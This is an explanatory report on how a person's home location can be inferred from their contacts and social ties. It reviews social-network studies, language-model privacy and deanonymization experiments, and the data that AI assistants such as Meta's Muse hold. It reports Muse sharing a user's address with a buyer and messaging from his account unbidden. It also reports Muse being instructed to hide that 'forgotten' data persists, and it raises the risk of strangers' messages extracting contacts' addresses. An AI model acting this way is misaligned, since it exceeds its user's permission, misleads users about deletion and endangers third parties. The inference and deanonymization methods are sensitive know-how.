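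Garcia's *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks* summarises a later analysis of Friendster, which found that accuracy grew with network size, with disclosure, and with the product of the two. Disclosure therefore increases accuracy more in a larger network, where an uploaded address book can connect an outsider to many people the network already has data on.

### Twitter and location

Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, applied the design to location. They asked whether Twitter could have worked out people's home locations before those people joined, using only data from friends who were already members.

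They drew account numbers at random and kept 1,017 users with English-language accounts and at least 50 friends and 50 followers. They counted anyone whom one of these users had mentioned at least four times as a contact, which gave 68,447 contacts. They assigned each person to the city where most of that person's geotagged tweets came from or, if there were none, to a place named in the profile. This located 630 of the 1,017 users and 38,936 of the contacts.

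To predict where a user lived, the researchers discarded contacts who had joined Twitter after the user or who had apparently not shared their contact lists. They then guessed the most common city among the remaining contacts. The median error was 68.7 km, and the guess was correct for 32% of users. Guesses made the same way from randomly chosen users had a median error of 6,308.9 km and were almost never the right city.

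That comparison rules out chance, but random guesses are easy to beat. The random users came from all over the world, while most of a person's earlier contacts lived in the same country as that person. Any method that got the country right would have had a far smaller error than random guessing. The baseline that Jurgens and colleagues used, which assigns a person the home location of one randomly chosen contact, would have been a harder test.

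Garcia and colleagues also consider their error of 68.7 km comparable to the errors of 28.3 to 57.2 km that methods achieve with full information. They take that range from the comparison of nine methods, where the 57 km result was a median of each user's *largest* error. The two studies therefore measured different things, and the gap between their results doesn't show how much accuracy an operator loses when someone has no account.

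The expected error fell roughly with the square root of the number of contacts who had shared their lists, so doubling that number cut the error by about 29%. But the rank correlation between the number of these contacts and the error was only −0.155, where −1 would mean that more contacts always went with a smaller error. Two people with the same number of these contacts could therefore have very different errors.

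The disclosure rate had an even weaker effect. Garcia and colleagues repeated the test with random samples of 10% to 90% of each person's earlier contacts, drawing 1,000 samples at each rate. The median error fell as the rate rose, but the correlation was only −0.06. With every earlier contact included, the median error was 72 km, no better than the 68.7 km from the contacts who had apparently shared their lists. Precog's *Collective Aspects of Privacy in the Twitter social network*, a summary by a research group involved in the study, concludes that inference works even if only 30% of a person's contacts disclose.

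One likely reason is that these users had many contacts, about 67 each. Even at a disclosure rate of 10%, a user whose contacts had all joined earlier would have had about seven left, some with a known city. Someone with five contacts on the platform would usually have one or none left at the same rate.

Location was also easier to predict than what people wrote about themselves. Garcia and colleagues tried to predict the content of users' profile biographies from their contacts' biographies, but did no better than chance overall. They succeeded only for users with an above-average number of contacts.

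### How close the simulation comes to a real non-user

Garcia and colleagues did not have users' contact lists, so they assumed that anyone who had tweeted from Twitter's iPhone or Android app had shared theirs. That group made up more than 78% of the people in the data. Some of them may have refused the app access to their contacts, in which case the true disclosure rate was lower.

The ties are a bigger problem, because they came from tweets that users wrote after joining, which Twitter could not have seen beforehand. Some of the contacts may be people the user first met on the site. An address book might also include a landlord, a dentist and an aunt whom its owner would never mention in a tweet. Such contacts could make the estimate better or worse, so the 68.7 km figure is only a rough guide to what Twitter could have done with real contact lists.

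The simulated outsiders all joined later, perhaps because many of their friends already had. If so, the operator would have more information about them than about someone who never joins. Horvát and colleagues cite two studies of students that found that members and non-members differed in age, ethnicity and gender, but not in social trust or concern about privacy. Neither study directly compared the contacts of members and non-members. A proper test would need volunteers who have never had an account to supply their addresses, and a platform to supply the contact lists in which those volunteers appear.

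Garcia and colleagues proposed such a test but did not try to improve their own method. They argued that researchers should settle the ethical questions before developing better ways to profile people who never signed up.

### What contacts' posts reveal

When someone deletes an account, their friends may keep posting. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) examines how much those posts reveal about what the person would write. Its percentages measure how predictable the person's text is, not the chance of finding their home.

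They collected about 31 million tweets from 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each user mentioned most. They used these tweets to estimate how often an ideal algorithm could correctly guess a user's next word, as Chen and colleagues did for the next place a person visits.

| Text available to the algorithm | Highest possible accuracy for the next word |
|---|---|
| The user's own past tweets | 53% |
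| Tweets from unlimited contacts (extrapolated) | 60.8% |
| Tweets from unlimited contacts and the user (extrapolated) | 64.0% |
| Tweets from unrelated people (extrapolated) | 51.2% |

Tweets from eight or nine contacts were enough to predict a user's tweets as well as the user's own past tweets did. Bagrow and colleagues conclude that a platform could keep about 95% of its potential accuracy after someone leaves (60.8% out of a possible 64.0%).

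The last row shows that unrelated people's tweets could supply much of that 95%, because people use the same common phrases and discuss the same news. Real contacts raise the limit by 9.6 percentage points over unrelated people, and the user's own tweets add another 3.2. By this measure, contacts supply about three quarters of the information specific to the user. Bagrow and colleagues did not build an algorithm that reached these limits.

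Contacts who often mentioned the user were more informative, but how often the user mentioned them made almost no difference. Someone without an account can't mention anyone, so this suggests that an observer may lose little by not having that person's mentions, at least for predicting text. Contacts with many ties of their own were less informative, much as celebrities are poor evidence of where their followers live.

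### Telephone records

Telephone companies hold records on people who avoid social networks. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell tested what such records reveal in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016). More than 800 volunteers installed an app that collected the numbers, times and lengths of their calls and texts, but not the content, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information*. The data covered over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts.

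The researchers mapped the businesses each volunteer had called, expecting local ones to cluster around the person's home. According to Infowarrior's *Even basic phone logs can reveal deeply personal information, researchers find*, this method gave the right city 57% of the time and came within 50 miles nearly 90% of the time. The study, as quoted by Boing Boing (2016), calls its dataset "small and unrepresentative" and notes that it relied on Facebook data for the true answers.

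The method is similar to inferring someone's location from their friends, but it uses businesses as the contacts whose locations are known. A business is often better evidence than a friend, because its address is public and people rarely call a hairdresser in a city they left years ago. But the researchers needed the person's own call log. If Tomas's friend gives an app access to her phone, the app may get records of her calls with Tomas, but not of his calls to the hairdresser. The 57% figure therefore applies to the phone company or an app on his own phone, not to someone who knows him only through his friends.

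According to Stanford News, the researchers estimated that US rules would have let the National Security Agency use phone records to examine about 25,000 people within two calls of a single suspect, most of whom would never have spoken to that suspect.

### What refusing an account achieves

Tomas can keep his own posts and contact list from a platform by never joining, but he can't delete his details from other people's phones. How much the platform learns about him depends partly on how many members have those details and how many of them upload their contacts. If *n* members have his details and each decides independently, the chance that at least one uploads them is 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ, where ρ is the disclosure rate.

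| Members with Tomas in their contacts | Disclosure rate | At least one uploads | At least five upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 27% | Impossible |
| 3 | 50% | 88% | Impossible |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.9% | 62% |
| 40 | 10% | 99% | 37% |
| 40 | 50% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

If forty members know Tomas, persuading one close friend not to upload would barely help him. A low disclosure rate protects him much more if he has few contacts on the platform. Real decisions to upload are probably not independent, since everyone in an office or family may use the same app. The risk for a particular person could therefore be higher or lower than the table shows.

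The operator must also combine the lists, as Facebook has done for its own members. Sarigol and colleagues describe a bug, reported in 2013, which revealed that the company had gathered members' email addresses and phone numbers from other people's contact lists. Garcia puts the number of affected users at 6 million. The incident shows that a large operator can match entries across address books, but not that Facebook used them to work out where non-members lived.

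If forty of Tomas's contacts used the same AI assistant, its operator could likewise see all forty ties only by pooling those users' data. The assistant would also have to import contacts, and the law would have to allow this use.

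## Experiments with language models given personal data

The simplest methods described so far use only contacts who list a location, so they ignore four of Marta's fourteen. A language model might be able to place some of those four from other clues. A phone number's area code suggests a region, an email signature may include an office address, and a group chat's name may include a place, as in "Elmstead Under-9s". A contact who suggests coffee before work tomorrow probably lives or works near Marta. No published experiment appears to have measured whether such clues improve estimates of where someone lives.

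Weak clues could still add up. In the example of Nadia and cities A and B, a contact known to live in A favours A by about 46 to 1. If a model can only estimate that a contact is 60% likely to live in A and 40% likely to live in B, that contact favours A by about 1.5 to 1. Ten such contacts together favour A by about 48 to 1, slightly more than one contact known to live there, if their clues are independent.

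Area codes may often violate that condition. Americans can keep a mobile number when they move, so the code may show only where someone lived when they got the number. If Marta's four unlocated contacts also went to school in Elmstead, their area codes would add to the evidence for Elmstead, even though all five may have left.

Messages might help a model identify old ties like these. "When are you coming back to visit?" suggests that the sender lives far away, and "I'll drop it round tonight" suggests that they live nearby, but a friend list doesn't show this difference. But messages also contain facts about the user's own home, so a model that reads them may not need the contacts.

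The older methods already depended heavily on how well researchers interpreted the place names in profiles. In their Truth Social study, Casanova and Alvarez used the language model GPT-4o mini to identify US states from free text, including text with typos, nicknames and city names. They did not compare results with and without the model, so their study doesn't show how much the model helped.

### PRIVA-SEE

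The experiment that comes closest to testing the hypothesis used PRIVA-SEE, a smartphone app that imitates how an advertising company might profile a phone's owner. Radway, Robert and colleagues paid 465 US adults $15 each to run the app on their own phones (*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, 2026).

Participants had to give the app at least partial access to their contacts, calendar, photos and current location. It uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, and ten photos. The system reduced each contact to a name, an area code and an organisation. It kept the organisation because people often use that field to note how they know someone, for example by entering the dating app where they met.

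Two open models that Meta released in 2024 drafted inferences from each type of data separately, Llama 3.3 from the text and location data and a version of Llama 3.2 from the photos. A further step chose five inferences for each participant, favouring those that seemed sensitive, specific and likely to be accurate. Participants rated how accurate each inference was and how comfortable they were with it, then rated the model's reasoning in the same way.

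Location was the most common subject, appearing in 24.7% of the inferences, and 1.9% contained an exact address. Participants rated 48.8% of all inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. Accuracy was higher when the model's stated reasoning mentioned certain kinds of data.

| Data mentioned in the stated reasoning | Inferences rated accurate |
|---|---|
| Area codes | 62.3% |
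| Calendar events or reminders | 59.3% |
| Contacts | 53.9% |
| Screenshots | 52.9% |
| All inferences | 48.8% |

The 62.3% covers inferences on every subject, from religion to income. It doesn't measure how often the system found someone's home, so it isn't evidence that area codes reveal where people live.

The overall figure of 48.8% is also hard to compare with other results. It is closer to precision than to recall, because the system chose which five statements to make about each person. Some statements were easy to get right, since 23.9% referred to "the user or someone close to them". Radway and colleagues point out that data brokers in an earlier study were only 24.4% accurate, but those brokers had to identify people's gender and age group and could not choose a topic they were surer of.

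Radway and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because companies have far more data and computing power. Current models would probably also do better than those from 2024.

The contact list revealed sensitive information, including information about other people. In one case, the model inferred from an entry for a paediatric genetics clinic that the user or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition. The participant rated this inference accurate.

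### Comfort with sharing contacts

Before and after using PRIVA-SEE, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to each type of data. Comfort with sharing contacts started low and fell the least. The coefficients of the fitted models imply the following chances that a typical participant would be somewhat or very uncomfortable.

| Type of data | Uncomfortable before | Uncomfortable after |
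|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 71% | 80% |
| Calendar | 41% | 62% |
| Location | 39% | 57% |
| Photos | 37% | 65% |

The exact size of the change for contacts is doubtful. Its standard error is about fifty times smaller than those for the other three types of data, although all four estimates come from the same participants. This suggests a problem with fitting the model for contacts. The study may also be missing the most reluctant people, since about half of the eligible people the researchers tried to recruit did not accept or consent.

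The ratings don't show why people were so reluctant to share their contacts. They may have wanted to protect their friends' phone numbers, without considering that a list of their friends could reveal where they themselves are. Even then, refusing access keeps an app from learning who they know, at least from their own phone.

### What the contact list contributed

PRIVA-SEE can't show how well a model locates people from their contacts, mainly because the model also had their current GPS position. Anyone who took part at home gave the system something very close to their address. To choose which photos to upload, the app also treated the most common location in a participant's photo coordinates as their probable home.

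Some of the errors came from using GPS. About 3.4% of the inaccuracies that participants described came from treating a participant's current location as their home, as happened to one participant who was in a doctor's office. An estimate based only on contacts would not make this mistake.

The participants' ratings are another limitation. A rating of "accurate" doesn't show how precise a statement was, so correctly naming someone's suburb counts the same as correctly giving their street address. Still, people know where they live, so they can probably judge a statement about their location better than one about the politics of their neighbourhood.

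The model's stated reasoning can't establish which data produced an inference, because a model can give a plausible explanation that played no part in producing its answer. One explanation can also cite several sources. In a case involving a genetics clinic, the reasoning combined the clinic's entry in the contact list with the participant's location. Participants who found an inference accurate also tended to find its reasoning accurate, with a correlation of 0.59, but they couldn't check which data had produced the inference.

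The system briefly produced something close to the missing evidence when the models drafted inferences from each type of data separately. Radway and colleagues did not report how often the drafts based on contacts named the right home town. A later analysis could not work this out, because the system deleted participants' data after the participants finished.

### Inferring location from people's own words

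Other experiments test how much a model can learn about people from their writing. An assistant with access to someone's messages has similar material.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal attributes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, named the right location 86.2% of the time. In an illustrative example, it placed a commuter in Melbourne because of a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used there. After a commercial tool removed the place names it detected, GPT-4 still named the right location about 55% of the time.

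The researchers determined the correct answers by reading the same comments, and they could also use search engines and the names of the forums. They scored only answers they were reasonably sure of, which left 232 locations for the 520 users. The 86.2% figure therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about people who had revealed their location. It doesn't mean the model could locate 86% of Reddit users. The experiment also didn't give the model data on users' social ties.

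More recent experiments give models years of posts, or images as well as text. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, created 50 synthetic social media users with 500 posts and 1,569 images. About 63% of the private facts that these posts exposed required combining clues from several posts. The researchers measured exposure with this score:

score = (sum of g × s over all exposed facts) / (sum of s over all exposed facts)

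Here *g* runs from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a correct and fully specific one, and *s* is the sensitivity of the fact, from 1 to 5. Suppose a model finds someone's city but not their address, which earns a *g* of 0.6 on a fact of sensitivity 4. It also exactly identifies a hobby, which has a sensitivity of 1. The score is (0.6 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 0.68.

The researchers' agent scored 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the best alternative. A version that didn't verify its evidence got more facts at least partly right but scored lower, so its correct answers must have been vaguer or about less sensitive facts.

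This agent stores its evidence in a graph that connects one user's posts to clues and guesses, rather than people to each other. *GraphProfiler* (2026) similarly builds a "personal knowledge graph" from a single user's posts. Neither system takes the user's ties to other people as input.

*InferPriv* (2026) tests a different risk for people who use assistants, that an observer could learn about them from an outgoing message alone. The observer has no access to the user's other data or social ties, so the test does not measure what an assistant could infer from the data it holds.

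### From posts or movements to a name

Someone who has identified a person may not need to infer their location, because a public directory may list their address. Two experiments from 2026 tested how well AI agents with web search can identify people.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 338 members of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts and removed direct identifiers such as names and account handles. The agent then correctly identified 226 people, or 67%. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

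This experiment came closer than the others to using social ties, because the summaries kept the names of people connected to the user. A mention of a colleague or co-founder could help the agent find the right person. But the agent had no social graph, and the researchers did not measure how much these names helped. They also note that people who link their accounts may be easier to identify than those who care about anonymity.

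The same researchers used an agent to try to identify 33 scientists from transcripts of their interviews with an AI system. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. This suggests that a conversation with an assistant can reveal who someone is even if they never state their name. However, the scientists had discussed their past research, which is unusually easy to match with public records.

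Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, started instead from location data, simulating three weeks of GPS records around the real homes and workplaces of 43 volunteers in Switzerland. They searched the web themselves and judged 25 of the volunteers to be fully identifiable. An agent correctly named 18 of these, or 42% of all the volunteers, and named one other person wrongly. On average, an attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24.

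The agent was not given social ties here either, and it began with data that pointed to particular buildings. A town-level estimate from contacts would be a much weaker starting point. The volunteers' public records are perhaps more relevant to assistants. Nineteen of the 43 appeared in a public residential register, and 17 had their name and home address on other websites. For many people, a web search for their name could therefore reveal more than an analysis of their friends.

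| Study | What the model received | Were ties an input? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Reddit comments | No | 86.2% of the scored locations correct |
| Peng and colleagues | Posts and images of synthetic users | No | Exposure score of 0.55 out of 1 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Summaries of forum posts | Only names mentioned in the text | 67% of users identified |
| Thees and colleagues | Simulated GPS data | No | 42% of volunteers identified |
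| Radway and colleagues | Contacts, calendar, photos and GPS position | Yes, with other data | 48.8% of inferences rated accurate |

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given a language model a person's contacts alone and scored its guess at their home location. A current model could certainly notice that, of Marta's ten contacts who list a location, eight list Elmstead. It is unknown how often a guess based on such a pattern would be right for real people, or whether a model would do better than a simple count of contacts' locations.

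The gap may exist partly because few researchers have worked on this kind of risk. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, examined 1,322 papers on AI privacy from the previous decade. About 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. Fewer than 8% dealt with inferring personal attributes, leaks through agents or gathering scattered public information.

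*Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a majority vote over neighbours' labels as one of its test attacks, but it tests trained graph models rather than assistants that read an address book.

A direct test would need volunteers with verified home addresses and at least four conditions, all applied to the same people.

| Condition | What it would measure |
|---|---|
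| Model with contacts only | How much the contact list reveals by itself |
| Model with messages only | How much the messages reveal by themselves |
| Model with both | Whether contacts add anything once the model has the messages |
| Majority vote over contacts' listed towns | What a simple count achieves without a language model |

A fifth condition would test the hypothesis about clues more directly. The model would estimate a town for each unlocated contact, and a majority vote would then count these towns along with the listed ones. Suppose the vote places 40% of volunteers correctly using only the listed towns and 55% with the model's estimates added, while the model's own guess of the volunteer's town is right for 57%. Most of the model's improvement over the first vote would then come from locating more contacts rather than from weighing them better.

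The contacts-only condition would have to exclude the volunteer's own contact card, GPS position and anything else that states their address, so that the model couldn't read the answer instead of inferring it. The model would also need to work without web search, since it might otherwise find the volunteer in a directory. The messages are harder to clean because people mention their own street, school or station in passing. Testing the model on the messages with and without such statements would show how much they contribute.

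The model should also be allowed to give no answer, so that the researchers can report its coverage as well as its accuracy. The volunteers should include people who have recently moved, because their old ties make the simple count most likely to fail, and messages might help most in those cases. A study the size of PRIVA-SEE, with 465 people, would be large enough to detect substantial differences, since a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

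Using synthetic address books would avoid collecting real people's data, but researchers would have to decide where each invented contact lived. If they placed contacts according to the Facebook curve, the test would partly measure how well the model recovered that curve. It would show little about people whose friends' locations don't fit it.

Using real address books raises the problem of consent again, because a volunteer's hundreds of contacts have not agreed to take part. Researchers could replace the contacts' names with numbers and keep only towns and area codes, which would be enough for the simplest version of the test. To find out whether signatures, group names and plans help, they would need much of the material that makes an address book or mailbox sensitive.

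## What assistants in use can see and keep

Radway and colleagues built PRIVA-SEE to imitate a company, so it shows what a model could do with a phone's data, not what products on the market do with it. A product can expose someone's location through their contacts only if it holds both their ties to other people and those people's locations, and if someone can search or combine the two. That someone could be the user, the company or a stranger who writes to the user's agent.

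Companies' own documents are the best starting point, but they mostly describe what a product may access and what the company promises, which can differ from what the product does in practice.

### Muse's pages on people

Muse, an AI agent that Meta released in the United States in September 2026, comes close to meeting all three conditions. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that works across a user's apps, has its own web browser and keeps running after the user closes the app. Muse can also read the user's email with permission.

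*Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (TIME, 2026) reports that Muse keeps pages on the user and on people who come up in the chats, messages and emails it has read, and updates them every hour. The pages record how the user met each person, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in the user's social group. Muse also keeps pages on people who don't use it. TIME analysed Muse's internal instructions, which are in files that users can open, and a Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings.

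WIRED reported much the same, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*. Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, had extracted Muse's instructions, including one to maintain a "page for every person in the user's life".

Muse therefore stores social ties in more detail than a friend list does, including how two people met. The Facebook model lacked this information when it placed Marta in the town she had left. An agent whose page on Tomas describes him as an old schoolmate could give his town less weight.

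It is less clear how often the pages contain contacts' locations, since TIME doesn't list home towns among the details the pages record. But Meta's example is an agent that remembers friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. A friend's move to another city is the same kind of fact, and people often mention such moves in messages.

In response to privacy concerns, Meta says that users control their own Muse. They choose which apps it connects to, can disconnect them later, and can tell it to "forget" specific things. Each Muse runs on its own *virtual machine*, a separate computer in Meta's cloud that other people's agents can't reach. Meta also says it doesn't share users' conversations or the data on these machines with its advertising systems.

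These controls belong to the user, although many of the pages are about other people. If Muse has a page on Tomas because Marta wrote about him, Marta, not Tomas, can tell Muse to forget him, and he may never learn that the page exists. Keeping the page away from advertisers doesn't stop Marta, or someone who has got into her account, from asking Muse where Tomas lives. TIME also found that telling Muse to forget a fact doesn't necessarily erase the message that contained it, and that Muse's instructions tell it not to mention this.

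Separate machines stop one user's agent from reading another's pages, but they don't stop Meta from reading them. Meta plans a version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that Meta can technically access the data in the current version. The encrypted version was not yet available in early October 2026.

Muse agents also send general lessons to Meta, such as when users respond best to reminders. They are instructed to remove names and other identifying details first. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product and doesn't share them directly between machines. Such a lesson would reveal nothing about where Tomas lives if the agents remove the details properly.

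Two reports raise doubts about how well these limits work. Jason Aten, a writer for Inc., said Muse had read his text messages although he remembered refusing it access, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*. This is one person's recollection, and he may have overlooked a setting. Wilkins cites a 404 Media report that Meta rushed just before launch to fix a flaw that would have let Muse users break into a database behind the agent. It is unclear whether that database held the pages on friends and family.

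### The address that Muse gave to a buyer

An AI agent can give a stranger private information without the stranger breaking into anything. The Associated Press reported in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) that Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, put Muse in charge of selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. Muse made a deal with a buyer and sent him Robb's home address, according to Sataua (2026) in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, and Robb did not know about the deal or the messages.

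According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to share it with potential buyers. Muse disclosed the stored address too early. It did not need to infer anything, and Robb's contacts were not involved.

Meta says that Muse checks with users before sensitive actions such as sending an email. But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that executives didn't want Muse to ask for approval too often, because people might approve requests without thinking. Muse therefore goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. A pickup location is meant to be shared with buyers, so Muse may have treated Robb's entry of one as permission to share it. IT之家's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易*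 (2026) reports that, according to Meta's David Singleton, the company looked into similar complaints and repeatedly found that Muse had followed users' direct instructions.

The same kind of failure could expose a user's contacts. If Marta's agent can read Tomas's address on his contact card, a message from a stranger might get the agent to reveal it. The address would be far more precise than a location inferred from his friends. The best of the large Twitter tests had a median error of about 6 km, whereas Robb's buyer went straight to the right building.

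Neither TIME's analysis nor these accounts of the sale describe Muse working out where someone lives from where their friends live. Showing that an assistant had done this would require a person whose address appeared nowhere in the material the assistant could read, and evidence that the answer came from the person's contacts. That evidence would be hard to get, since a model's own explanation isn't reliable evidence of how it reached its answer.

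### What Meta holds outside Muse

Meta can learn who knows whom without Muse. Under the version of its *Privacy Policy* that took effect in December 2025, the company may use people's friends, followers and other connections, as well as location-related information, to personalise its products, including its AI features.

Some of that location information can come from other people. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, quotes a passage in which Meta counts "where you live" as location-related information. According to the passage, such information can be based on precise device location, internet addresses, and how the person and others use Meta's products, such as check-ins. ConductAtlas also quotes a more general statement that Meta infers things about people from others' activity.

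This wording is broad enough to cover inferring where a member lives from where their friends live, which Backstrom and colleagues did at Facebook in 2010, but it doesn't show that Meta does so now. The passage's examples are check-ins and events, and Meta usually has better evidence of a member's location, such as an IP address.

Meta may have no device or internet address for people without an account. But when users of Facebook, Messenger or Instagram turn on contact uploading, Meta collects the names, phone numbers and email addresses in their address books every day, including those of non-users. It uses this information to suggest friends, investigate suspicious activity and count people accurately, among other purposes. Meta does not list postal addresses among the details it collects.

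Meta can still link a non-user to people whose locations it knows, because those who upload the non-user's contact details are members, and Meta probably knows roughly where most of them live. The Meta AI app, which is separate from Muse, could supply both social ties and locations. Meta states in the app's Apple App Store listing that it may collect contacts and location and link them to the user's identity.

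### OpenAI's contact import

OpenAI's optional contact import, which helps people find others they know who use its services, takes much less. As OpenAI described it in April 2026, the feature takes only phone numbers, converts them into codes (*hashing*) and deletes the contact list after matching the codes with existing accounts. Hashing hides the number, but the same number must always give the same code for the matching to work.

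Deleting the list doesn't delete the record of who is connected to whom. In its explanation for people without an account, OpenAI says that it stores the hashed numbers and links them to the user who uploaded them, so that it can suggest a connection if someone later signs up with the same number. Its explanation for users doesn't mention this link. If Marta imports 300 contacts, OpenAI deletes her list but may keep 300 hashed numbers linked to her account. These form an ego network without names, and if Tomas, one of her contacts, joins two years later, OpenAI can use his number to identify one of them.

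If forty users import Tomas's phone number, OpenAI can have the same code attached to forty accounts before he signs up. To estimate where Tomas lives, OpenAI would also need to know where some of those users live. Contact import doesn't provide that, and OpenAI says it keeps the codes to help people connect. Whatever their legal status, the codes hide his phone number from someone who looks at the database, but not how many users have him as a contact.

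OpenAI also tells non-users that their ability to exercise their privacy rights may be limited because importing takes only seconds. This reason makes sense for the contact list but less so for the codes, which may remain for years.

None of these limits applies to messages that users let ChatGPT or OpenAI's agents read. Sataua reports that OpenAI's always-on agents, called "dots", can connect to workplace platforms such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Workplace chats show people's names, and colleagues often mention offices, commutes and working hours. A user who refuses to import contacts for privacy reasons could still reveal much more about colleagues by connecting an agent to such a chat.

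Colleagues are probably better evidence of where someone works than of where they live, and may not be evidence of either if the whole company works remotely.

Users can stop dots and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but this doesn't automatically delete what an agent has already received. Users can also ask OpenAI to delete personal information. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data that an agent has already seen.

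### Mail, messages and contact cards

Google's assistant, Gemini, can also use material that shows both social ties and locations. Google says that Gemini can summarise emails from Gmail, search Google Photos, and find and manage details about the user's contacts, which may include street addresses. Users can connect or disconnect apps in the settings, but some apps are connected by default.

On Android phones, Gemini can also send messages through the default messaging app or WhatsApp. Permission to send messages is different from permission to read them. An assistant that messages Tomas for Marta needs to know only that she knows him, while one that reads ten years of her mail could see most of the people she knows and where many of them live.

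Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps* describes similar features on the iPhone, where the company's assistant, Claude, can draft messages, emails and calendar events and find locations. If the user allows it, Claude can also get the phone's current position from its location services. This position is more precise than any estimate based on friends, although it may not be where the user lives.

| Product or feature | Ties | Contacts' locations | Who can search or combine them |
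|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Pages on people in the user's chats, messages and emails | Any that appear in this material | The user, and technically Meta until the user can encrypt the data |
| Facebook, Messenger and Instagram | Friends, followers and uploaded address books | Members' own location data | Meta |
| OpenAI's contact import | Hashed phone numbers linked to the uploader | None | OpenAI, to match accounts |
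| OpenAI's dots | People in connected workplace chats | Any that appear in the chats | The user |
| Gemini | Contacts and Gmail, if connected | Contact cards and emails | The user |
| Claude on the iPhone | People the user asks it to write to | Any that the user supplies | The user |

The last column covers only the main access that the companies describe. An intruder could search the same data, and a court could order a company to hand it over. For people like Tomas, the products differ most in whether they hold a few facts for one task or keep building a record of everyone the user knows.

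### What one assistant can infer

An assistant that reads Marta's mail seldom needs her contacts to find out where she lives, since a bill or delivery notice will probably give her address. Contacts matter more if she has connected her address book but withheld her mail and location. The assistant would then see everyone in the address book, including any contacts she hides on social networks. It could make a good estimate of where she lives if enough of their cards listed a town.

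For Tomas, the assistant may have only his tie to Marta. The closest available measurement is the Facebook test in which copying a random friend's location placed 46.3% of users within 25 miles of home. Because the friend was picked at random, an average of 46.3% of a user's located friends must have lived within 25 miles of that user. If Marta were like the average user in that test, an assistant that assumed all her contacts lived near her would be right for a little under half of them.

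The assistant wouldn't know which half of Marta's contacts live near her. Some are easier to judge than others, since a plumber almost certainly works nearby and a cousin may live anywhere. The figure is also a very rough guide, because it comes from pairs of Facebook friends in 2010 who had both entered a street address, and many people in a phone's address book are not friends. If Marta moved recently, far fewer than half of her contacts may live near her.

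Group chats and copied emails can reveal more of Tomas's ties. If he and Marta are both in a running club's chat, and six of the other members live in or near Elmstead, he probably lives within reach of Elmstead too. Because the six all come from one club, they mainly show that the club is local. A chat of old university friends who live in nine different cities would give almost no evidence of where he lives.

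The assistant also sees a biased sample of Tomas's friends, because it sees only those who have some contact with Marta. They are more likely than his other friends to live near her. If Tomas moved to another city five years ago, the friends he has made there may never appear in her messages. The assistant would see several of his friends in Elmstead and could become more confident, wrongly, that he lives there too.

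### An operator that combines users

An operator that pooled its users' data could combine information about Tomas from several people who know him. How much this would help depends on how many of them use the product. Suppose he has 200 acquaintances in the United States, each equally likely to use a particular agent. The table below assumes a population of about 340 million, and its first row uses TIME's figure for Muse in October 2026.

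| Users of the agent | Average number who know Tomas | Chance that at least one knows him | Chance that at least five know him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 2.4 | 91% | 9% |
| 10 million | 5.9 | 99.7% | 70% |
| 20 million | 11.8 | Almost certain | 99% |

An operator with 4 million users would know the locations of at least five friends, the cut-off used by Backstrom and colleagues, for few people like Tomas, but with 20 million users it would do so for nearly all of them. The number of people exposed this way can therefore rise much faster than the number of users.

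The calculation assumes that every acquaintance who uses the agent has given it access to material that mentions Tomas, which makes the figures too high. It also assumes that people start using the agent independently of their friends. If groups adopt it together, some non-users would have many ties in the data and others would have none.

If the Facebook results for one random friend and for 16 or more friends with known locations both applied here, combining data from many users would raise the success rate from a little under half to about two thirds. The operator could also judge its estimates by checking whether the ties agreed, which an assistant with a single tie can't do.

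Meta doesn't mention merging different users' pages about the same person in its description of Muse, and Muse's separate machines are meant to keep agents apart. Encryption with a key that only the user holds would prevent Meta from merging the pages, if it works as Meta describes. The encryption wouldn't affect the data on friendships and address books that Meta already holds through its social networks.

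### Agents that read public lists

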